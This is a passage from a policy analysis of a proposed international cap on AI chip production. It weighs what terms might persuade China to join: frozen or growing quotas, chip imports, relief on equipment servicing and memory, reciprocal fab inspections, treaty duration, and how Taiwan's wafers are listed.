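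New fabs would make little difference to what China could do in the first days after leaving. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 H100s would reach it in little more than a day. China already owns far more chips than that, so monitoring of existing data centres would have to guard against this whatever share of new production China received.

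If China left the agreement, its extra fabs would matter in the longer race that followed. China would start slowly, because an Ascend takes months longer to make than a comparable chip at TSMC. That would give the other parties time to respond, and they would have more capacity to do so. The United States could also leave, and TSMC could then return to making far more chips than SMIC, so Beijing would want some capacity as insurance.

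A frozen share would not remove the risk either. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC will have 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips need only about 7,000 of them. If China left and used all of them for AI chips, SMIC could supply enough dies for about 7.8 million H100-equivalents a year at a 30 percent yield, nine times the frozen allowance. Memory would then be the limit, but CXMT could expand its ordinary memory production under a quota that counted only logic wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has money to build with. Inspectors tracking HBM, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would have to watch for ordinary memory lines switching to it.

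The withdrawal objection is also weaker if the alternative is no agreement. Without one, China would build as much capacity as it could, perhaps enough for 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, with no inspectors present. Under the 25 percent rule it would be allowed about 2 million. Room to grow is more dangerous than a frozen share that China accepts and keeps to, but China probably would not accept a frozen share, and if it did, it would have a strong reason to leave around 2029.

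The objection has force if room to grow comes with foreign machines. Chinese fabs built with Chinese equipment would mostly exist whether or not China joined, but China could not otherwise get an EUV machine from ASML, and SMIC could keep using it after China left the agreement. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the two proposals that cap chip production also restrict exports of fab equipment. The parties could therefore let China's allowance grow while leaving the equipment controls in place. They could also limit installed AI capacity to what the next year's allowance requires, although SMIC's phone-chip lines would make this hard to enforce.

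### Washington's lead, and the other countries

An American opponent would say that Washington will never agree to let its lead shrink, let alone pay for it. McGuire writes that the American edge in AI "rests on one foundation: access to advanced computing power", and that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On that view, giving China room to grow would give up the only advantage the United States has.

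But anyone who holds this view should object to the cap itself far more than to giving China room to grow. The cap would cut Nvidia's production by around 75 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The 25 percent rule would transfer another 0.5 million to China that year, less than 1 percent as much. Even if China's share were frozen, the United States would have a smaller lead than it could expect without an agreement. Washington would sign only if it had decided that the world's total computing power was a bigger danger than China's part of it, and a government that believed this could probably accept a lead of 10 to 1.

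The reply is less convincing if China's share would rise to 15 percent. A lead of 6 to 1 might not be comfortable if Chinese developers were better at getting results from limited computing power, as Semafor suggests they are becoming. Washington would also worry that the share would not stop at 15 percent, so it could ask for a fixed ceiling and a review before each increase. It would not have to pay for China's growth, since Chinese companies and the state are already financing their own fabs, but it would have to stop treating every new Chinese fab as a reason for more controls.

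Finally, the European Union, South Korea and Japan, which all hold quotas in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, could demand the same terms, and so could India because of its population. If China and these four were each promised 15 percent, only a quarter of the total would be left for the United States and Taiwan, which is impossible while most AI dies come from Taiwan.

The parties would need a rule that explained why China qualified for room to grow and most other countries did not. They could limit it to members whose production had been restricted by other members' export controls. The European Union, Japan and South Korea would not qualify, because they can all buy EUV machines. China's room to grow could end if the controls did. A rule based on output per person would be closer to the one in the Montreal Protocol, but it would also admit India and many other countries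 that make no advanced chips. Those countries might not use their allowances for years, but they could ask to sell them, and the United States and Taiwan would be the obvious buyers.

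## Other terms that might bring Beijing in

A tight cap on AI chips leaves China's production little room to grow, so the other parties would probably have to offer Beijing something more. Some possible terms are things Washington and Beijing already trade, and others have precedents in arms control. The figures below continue the earlier example, in which the cap stays at the 2026 total of 23.9 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's allowance is frozen at 0.88 million.

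### Access to foreign AI chips

Foreign chips are the quickest benefit on offer, because China could install them without building anything. To keep receiving about 10 percent of the world's new AI computing power under the cap, China would need about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year, of which Huawei could make 0.88 million. The other 1.5 million would be about 6.5 percent of Nvidia's output, or twice as many H200s as Washington cleared for Chinese buyers in 2026.

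Under a cap, every chip sold to China is one that an American or European company cannot buy, and the sales would also shrink the US lead in installed computing power. Washington could take money in return, as it already does. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Nvidia pays the US government a quarter of its revenue from advanced chip sales to China.

Chinese companies want American chips. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If China lost that quarter, it would have to expand the rest by a third to make up for it. The American rule of November 2026 targets this rented computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS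 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need American permission to rent chips it has already installed to Chinese companies on a large scale. An offer of chips would be worth much more to China if it also let Chinese companies rent from those data centres.

The Chinese government has shown less interest, and its customs service blocked the H200. The H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, The Straits Times reports, so a treaty that guaranteed only H200s would offer Beijing what it has already turned down. Trump has suggested that Washington could allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Those sales would give China a better chip but still keep it a generation or more behind.

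Beijing's best reason to refuse is that Washington could cut off chip imports at any time. Rhodium Group argued in 2025 that H20 sales would not end investment in Huawei's chips, because Chinese firms had learned to prepare for another crackdown. A treaty could reduce this risk: if suppliers delivered fewer chips than promised in one year, China's production allowance would rise by the shortfall in the next. Chips that Chinese customs turned away would have to count as delivered, or Beijing could raise its allowance by refusing them. The protection would still be incomplete, because SMIC might need years to replace the missing chips.

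### Lithography, servicing and memory

Relief from export controls on equipment and memory would ease China's worst shortages. But it would also increase the production capacity that a quota is meant to limit, and China would keep any new machines if it left the agreement. How serious these problems are depends on the kind of relief.

EUV machines would be the most valuable offer to Beijing and the riskiest for the other parties. Every extra DUV exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. In the earlier illustration, each advanced wafer needed 60 DUV exposures. If EUV machines replaced 20 of them, the same DUV scanners could process 50 percent more wafers, and more of the dies would probably work. Because the same machines would raise both capacity and yield, the parties could not sell China one benefit without the other.

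China has less need for more DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But the same article says that yields in Chinese fabs would degrade within 12 to 18 months without maintenance from ASML.

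The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end that maintenance along with new sales. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers a deadline to match American restrictions, after which Washington could apply its own rules to their machines. Reported deadlines differ because the bill has two versions. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill, gives 150 days plus a possible waiver of up to 90 days for the Senate version, and 240 days for the House version. In early December 2026 Congress was deciding whether to add the bill to the annual defence budget.

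A promise of continued servicing would therefore mostly protect something China already has. It would cost the suppliers nothing, and ASML's finance chief has said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to IO+. It would also give China a reason to stay in the agreement, because the engineers would leave if it withdrew. That reason would be weaker if Chinese firms could manage without ASML. A lithography specialist who writes under the name Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that after a ban, the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, so the offer will probably lose value each year.

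The parties could try to limit relief to better yields or cheaper production within a fixed quota. Servicing, spare parts and the instruments that find defects would suit this purpose better than scanners. Industry insiders put the yield of SMIC's method at about 40 percent, against a usual 80 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Reaching 80 percent would cut the wafers needed for Huawei's 2026 chips from about 64,000 to about 32,000. That would save about $320 million a year at the $10,000 a wafer assumed earlier, or 4 percent of what Huawei reportedly spent on chip equipment in 2024. SMIC could also use the spare wafers for about 10 million phone processors. These gains are too small to persuade Beijing to accept a quota it otherwise disliked.

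Whether such relief would in effect raise China's quota depends on the unit. If the quota counted finished chips or H100-equivalents, a higher yield would make China's allowance cheaper to produce without increasing it. If it counted wafers, the relief would give China room to grow, because doubling the yield would double its permitted computing power.

China could leave the agreement whatever unit the cap uses. At a 40 percent yield, 60,000 advanced wafers a month would supply enough dies for about 10 million H100-equivalents a year, and at an 80 percent yield, about 21 million. Both figures assume enough memory to finish the chips, and China does not have that much. Tight control over memory would therefore make it easier for the parties to accept better yields.

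Foreign HBM fits a fixed quota better than any other form of relief. Each stack goes into one chip, so deliveries would not add to China's manufacturing capacity. If Huawei could make only 0.3 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2027, it would need about 4.6 million foreign stacks to fill a frozen allowance, at four stacks for each Ascend 950DT. South Korean and American memory makers would probably have stacks to spare, since the cap would stop Nvidia from doubling its output. The suppliers should release them in small batches, as Huawei finishes chips, so that China could not build another stockpile.

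Beijing might still reject foreign HBM to protect CXMT, as it rejected the H200 to protect Huawei. The comparison is imperfect because foreign HBM would help Huawei sell more chips, while the H200 competes with them. Washington would have a simpler objection to memory relief, which is that it would help China fill an allowance that could otherwise go partly unused.

### Deeper cuts by the leading producers

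China's condition for talks on nuclear reductions is that the United States and Russia cut first. The equivalent for chips would be a lower global cap with a guaranteed minimum for China, so that its allowance did not shrink too. If Nvidia halved its 2026 output and Huawei kept its 0.88 million H100-equivalents, Nvidia's lead would fall from 26:1 to 13:1, and China would not need any foreign machines to narrow the gap.

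Nvidia would have to cut its output by 62 percent to reduce the lead to 10 to 1. Raising China's allowance by 25 percent a year would reach the same ratio by 2030 while cutting Nvidia's output by only 5.5 percent. Taiwan would bear much of the cost of deep cuts, because TSMC makes most of the dies. A government that thought the world already had too much AI computing power might want the lower total anyway, so it would give up little extra by making this concession to China.

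Beijing might value deep cuts less than the ratio suggests, because they would not affect chips already installed. American owners hold most of those, and the chips would stay important for longer if the world produced fewer new ones. TSMC could also restart its idle lines if the agreement collapsed, so Beijing would probably ask it to dismantle them or at least shut them down under inspection. TSMC would want to use them for other chips.

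### Inspections at TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Equal inspections would answer the Fudan University scholars' complaint about one-way disclosure. They would also let Beijing check whether TSMC was keeping to a limit, which it could not otherwise do. Samsung and Intel make far fewer AI dies than TSMC, but they would have to be included because both could take over production that TSMC gave up.

The agreement would need to define "equal". If inspectors spent the same time on each wafer, they would spend three times as long on Nvidia's 2026 production as on Huawei's, going by the earlier wafer estimates. If they spent the same time at each plant, SMIC would get more scrutiny per chip. Inspections would also carry different risks for SMIC and TSMC. An inspector at SMIC might find machines supplied in breach of export controls, while one at TSMC would be more likely to see manufacturing methods that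 SMIC would want to copy.

Industrial espionage is a serious danger and the best argument against this term. TSMC's advantage lies largely in thousands of small adjustments its engineers have made to each process, and an inspector who understood them well enough to count wafers might also be able to pass them on. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals for such inspections, but they judge only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and sovereignty problems.

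Older treaties limited what inspectors could see, and a chip agreement could do the same. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah, checked what came out of the gates without touring the production line. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a plant cover sensitive equipment during some visits, and China has hosted hundreds of inspections under it. A chip agreement could put counters at the doors of each fab, use inspectors from countries without advanced fabs, and let each company object to individual inspectors.

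Counting wafers at the gate would show how many left TSMC but not always which were for AI, so inspectors would also need a register of the masks in use. Washington could accept a scheme like this if TSMC and Intel did. Beijing would value it mainly as a condition of opening SMIC to inspectors. Equal inspection would make a quota less humiliating for China, but it would not increase a small share.

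### A fixed term and a right to leave

A fixed term would limit how long China was bound by a share it disliked. A short term would be especially attractive, because under the earlier projections a frozen share would constrain China little before 2029 but a great deal in 2030.

Washington would therefore want a term that ran to at least 2030, so that the limit also restrained China, while Beijing would want one that ended in 2028 or 2029. Beijing's trade truce with the United States suggests it likes short terms. The two governments agreed the truce in October 2025 and have extended it to 10 January 2027, and analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* think Beijing is content to keep talking and leave the truce as it is.

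With an expiry date, everyone would also know when to have new fabs ready. One remedy would be to let only the shares expire and keep the cap and the inspections in place. The parties would have to agree what happened if talks on new shares failed. If the old shares carried over, Washington could keep them forever by refusing to negotiate. An automatic rise in China's share, by an agreed amount, would give Washington a reason to negotiate and Beijing less reason to leave.

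Beijing would be unlikely to sign without a right to leave, though that right would probably not persuade it by itself. The New START warhead treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of five years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a member can leave with three months' notice. A chip agreement could require a year's notice, with inspections continuing during that year. This would add to the head start that the other parties already have from TSMC's faster production. They would give up little by offering a right to leave on these terms.

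### Relief in other disputes

Washington has already traded relief from a chip-related rule for Chinese concessions on minerals. In September 2025 the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. It then suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending restrictions on rare earths, the metals needed for strong magnets and many electronic parts (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States extended its suspension by two months (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), and Beijing extended its own for the same period (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

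Beijing has also protected the truce when it had a reason to retaliate. On 16 November Washington announced its rule on rented computing power, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's waiver on gallium, germanium and antimony exports would soon expire, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* described the expiry as a test of China's resolve. Eight days after the American announcement, Beijing extended the waiver to 27 January 2027 but kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that stopping the spiral of new export controls was very important for China. A binding promise of no new controls could therefore be worth more to Beijing than the removal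 of a few old ones.

Such promises are hard to make credible. Crowell & Moring notes that the Affiliates Rule is only suspended and that the US government can reinstate it without further notice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a deal in September 2025 that China had got "the promise of things that won't happen", according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Under a chip quota, Beijing would give up something longer-lasting than such promises, since a fab that SMIC did not build in 2028 would still be missing in 2032.

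Washington might also lift some blacklistings partly in return for rare earths. HeadTopics reports that China's shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated. But each government could then use the quota as leverage in other disputes. A quarrel over tariffs or soybeans could interrupt inspections at SMIC, as one over magnets has already affected sales of AI chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in 2025 that Washington had allowed sales of the H20 in return for magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange, according to Rhodium Group.

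The most useful relief from blacklists would be tied directly to the quota. To remove Beijing's main reason for leaving things out of its declaration, the United States could promise not to blacklist anyone, or prosecute American suppliers, because of what the declaration revealed. Congress would dislike forgiving violations, but the United States would get a much better count of China's equipment. Beijing might still doubt the promise, since American officials could claim to have learned the same facts elsewhere.

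### How to list Taiwan's wafers

TSMC's plants in Taiwan would make most of the wafers under a quota, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign an agreement that listed Taiwan and China as separate producers. If the agreement instead counted Taiwan's wafers as China's, China would hold most of the world's quota on paper, and neither Washington nor Taipei would sign.

The World Trade Organization offers a way around this. Its founding agreement admits states and any "separate customs territory" with full control of its foreign trade. China joined in December 2001. Taiwan joined three weeks later as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. Beijing accepted this partly because the name implied nothing about statehood and China entered first. A chip agreement could likewise admit customs territories and list Taiwan as Chinese Taipei.

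Beijing has already accepted a published quota table that gave Taiwan a larger share than China, though for tuna, which matters far less to it than chips. Both take part in the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which limits tuna catches. Under limits adopted in 2018, China's longline fleet could catch 8,224 tonnes of bigeye tuna a year, and Taiwan's, listed as Chinese Taipei, could catch 10,481 tonnes.

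Beijing has also become less tolerant of Taiwan's participation in international bodies. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer under the name Chinese Taipei from 2009 to 2016, and Beijing has opposed its attendance ever since. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi told Trump that relations could suffer setbacks if the United States did not keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan, according to HeadTopics. Beijing might ask for an American concession on Taiwan's status in return for accepting any formula for its participation, and Washington would find that much harder to grant than chips or machines.

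The table could avoid naming Taiwan by listing companies or chip designers instead. An annex could give TSMC, as operator of certain plants, an allowance in the same form as SMIC's. Or the parties could count each wafer toward the share of the chip designer's country, so dies that TSMC made for Huawei would count as Chinese. Beijing might dislike seeing Taiwanese production under an American heading, but the same rule would apply to every designer.

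These choices would also decide who held the quota if control of Taiwan changed. If quotas were assigned by location, whoever governed the island would have a claim to most of the world's permitted AI chips, which would be another reason to want it. A clause cancelling the allowance after an invasion would solve this, but Beijing would not sign a text that foresaw one. If the allowance belonged to the chip's designer, taking the fabs would bring no quota, and the treaty would not have to mention an invasion.

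Inspectors would still need to enter TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the island's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States, and its reports list the island as "Taiwan, China". Taipei rejects that name but admits the inspectors. A chip agreement could use a similar arrangement, with Taiwan declaring itself bound, as the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests. Chinese nationals could hardly serve as inspectors there, so Beijing would have to rely on people from other countries. Washington would then have to accept the same restriction on Americans at SMIC.

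The most workable terms would probably list the allowance by chip designer and the plants by company, with a separate declaration by Taiwan. Beijing could sign that text without recognising Taiwan. Taipei would have to enforce limits it had little formal part in negotiating, although it has accepted similar arrangements before.

### Three packages compared

The packages below combine these terms in different ways. All assume the same cap, equal inspections and a right to leave.

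Under the first set of terms, China gets only a frozen share. Under the second, it can also import 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, enough to keep its present 10 percent of new computing power. The third gives it a guaranteed minimum of 0.88 million H100-equivalents, growing by 25 percent a year, and eases export controls only on servicing, spare parts, measuring instruments and foreign HBM, which is released in batches. EUV machines and new scanners stay under export controls.

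| | Frozen share alone | Frozen share with imports | Minimum, growth and limited relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's own output in 2030 | 0.88 million | 0.88 million | 2.15 million |
| New computing power for China in 2030 | 0.88 million | 2.4 million | 2.15 million |
| New computing power for China, 2027–2030 | 3.5 million | 9.6 million | 6.4 million |
| New computing power elsewhere for each Chinese unit in 2030 | 26 | 9 | 10 |
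| What China depends on | Its own memory | Foreign chips every year | Foreign memory until about 2028, then servicing |
| Main risk for the others | China refuses, or leaves around 2029 | China resells or hoards chips | SMIC gets more from every wafer if China leaves |

All quantities are in H100-equivalents.

On these figures, the frozen share alone is the worst of the three options for Beijing. It would stop Nvidia from pulling further ahead but offer nothing to the officials and companies who want a bigger industry. Washington would prefer this option but is less likely to get it than either of the others.

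The other two would leave China in nearly the same relative position in 2030. Imports would give it more computing power sooner, with 2.4 million H100-equivalents in 2027 against 1.1 million under the growing allowance. The allowance would overtake imports in 2031, when it would reach about 2.7 million. The main difference is that imports would make China depend on American decisions every year. With growth and limited relief, Huawei would need about 9 million foreign HBM stacks in 2027 and 2028, on the earlier forecast of Chinese memory production, and could then fill its allowance without them. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would accept less computing power in return for that independence.

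The imports package would become more attractive if the November 2026 rule worked. Chinese companies that could no longer rent chips abroad might then press Beijing to accept the ones it had refused. The promise to raise China's allowance if deliveries fell short would also help. But if Chinese customs keeps turning away H200s through 2027 despite the rule, the package will look nearly worthless as an inducement.

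Washington would probably rather allow China more chip imports than let it expand production with relief from equipment controls. Rhodium Group separates "transactional" controls, which the Trump administration uses for bargaining, from "foundational" ones on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold back Chinese production. It expected the administration to keep the equipment controls even while letting better Nvidia chips into China, and noted that Nvidia would want them kept because they restrain Huawei. ASML, other toolmakers and the Dutch government, which opposes the MATCH Act, have the opposite interest. The Dutch government is the foreign government most able to offer China equipment servicing, and it is therefore already willing, so the obstacle is Washington.

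That obstacle may soon get larger. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and an analyst at the International Crisis Group told NDTV that they were signalling a push for stricter chip controls. If the MATCH Act becomes law, the president could not simply promise ASML's servicing as part of a deal. The main complaint in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* is that Congress would take concessions away from its own negotiator. The House text would also bar the government from using its waiver to accept weaker Dutch rules. Washington would then need a vote in Congress before it could offer the package with growth and limited relief, while the president would still largely control chip sales.
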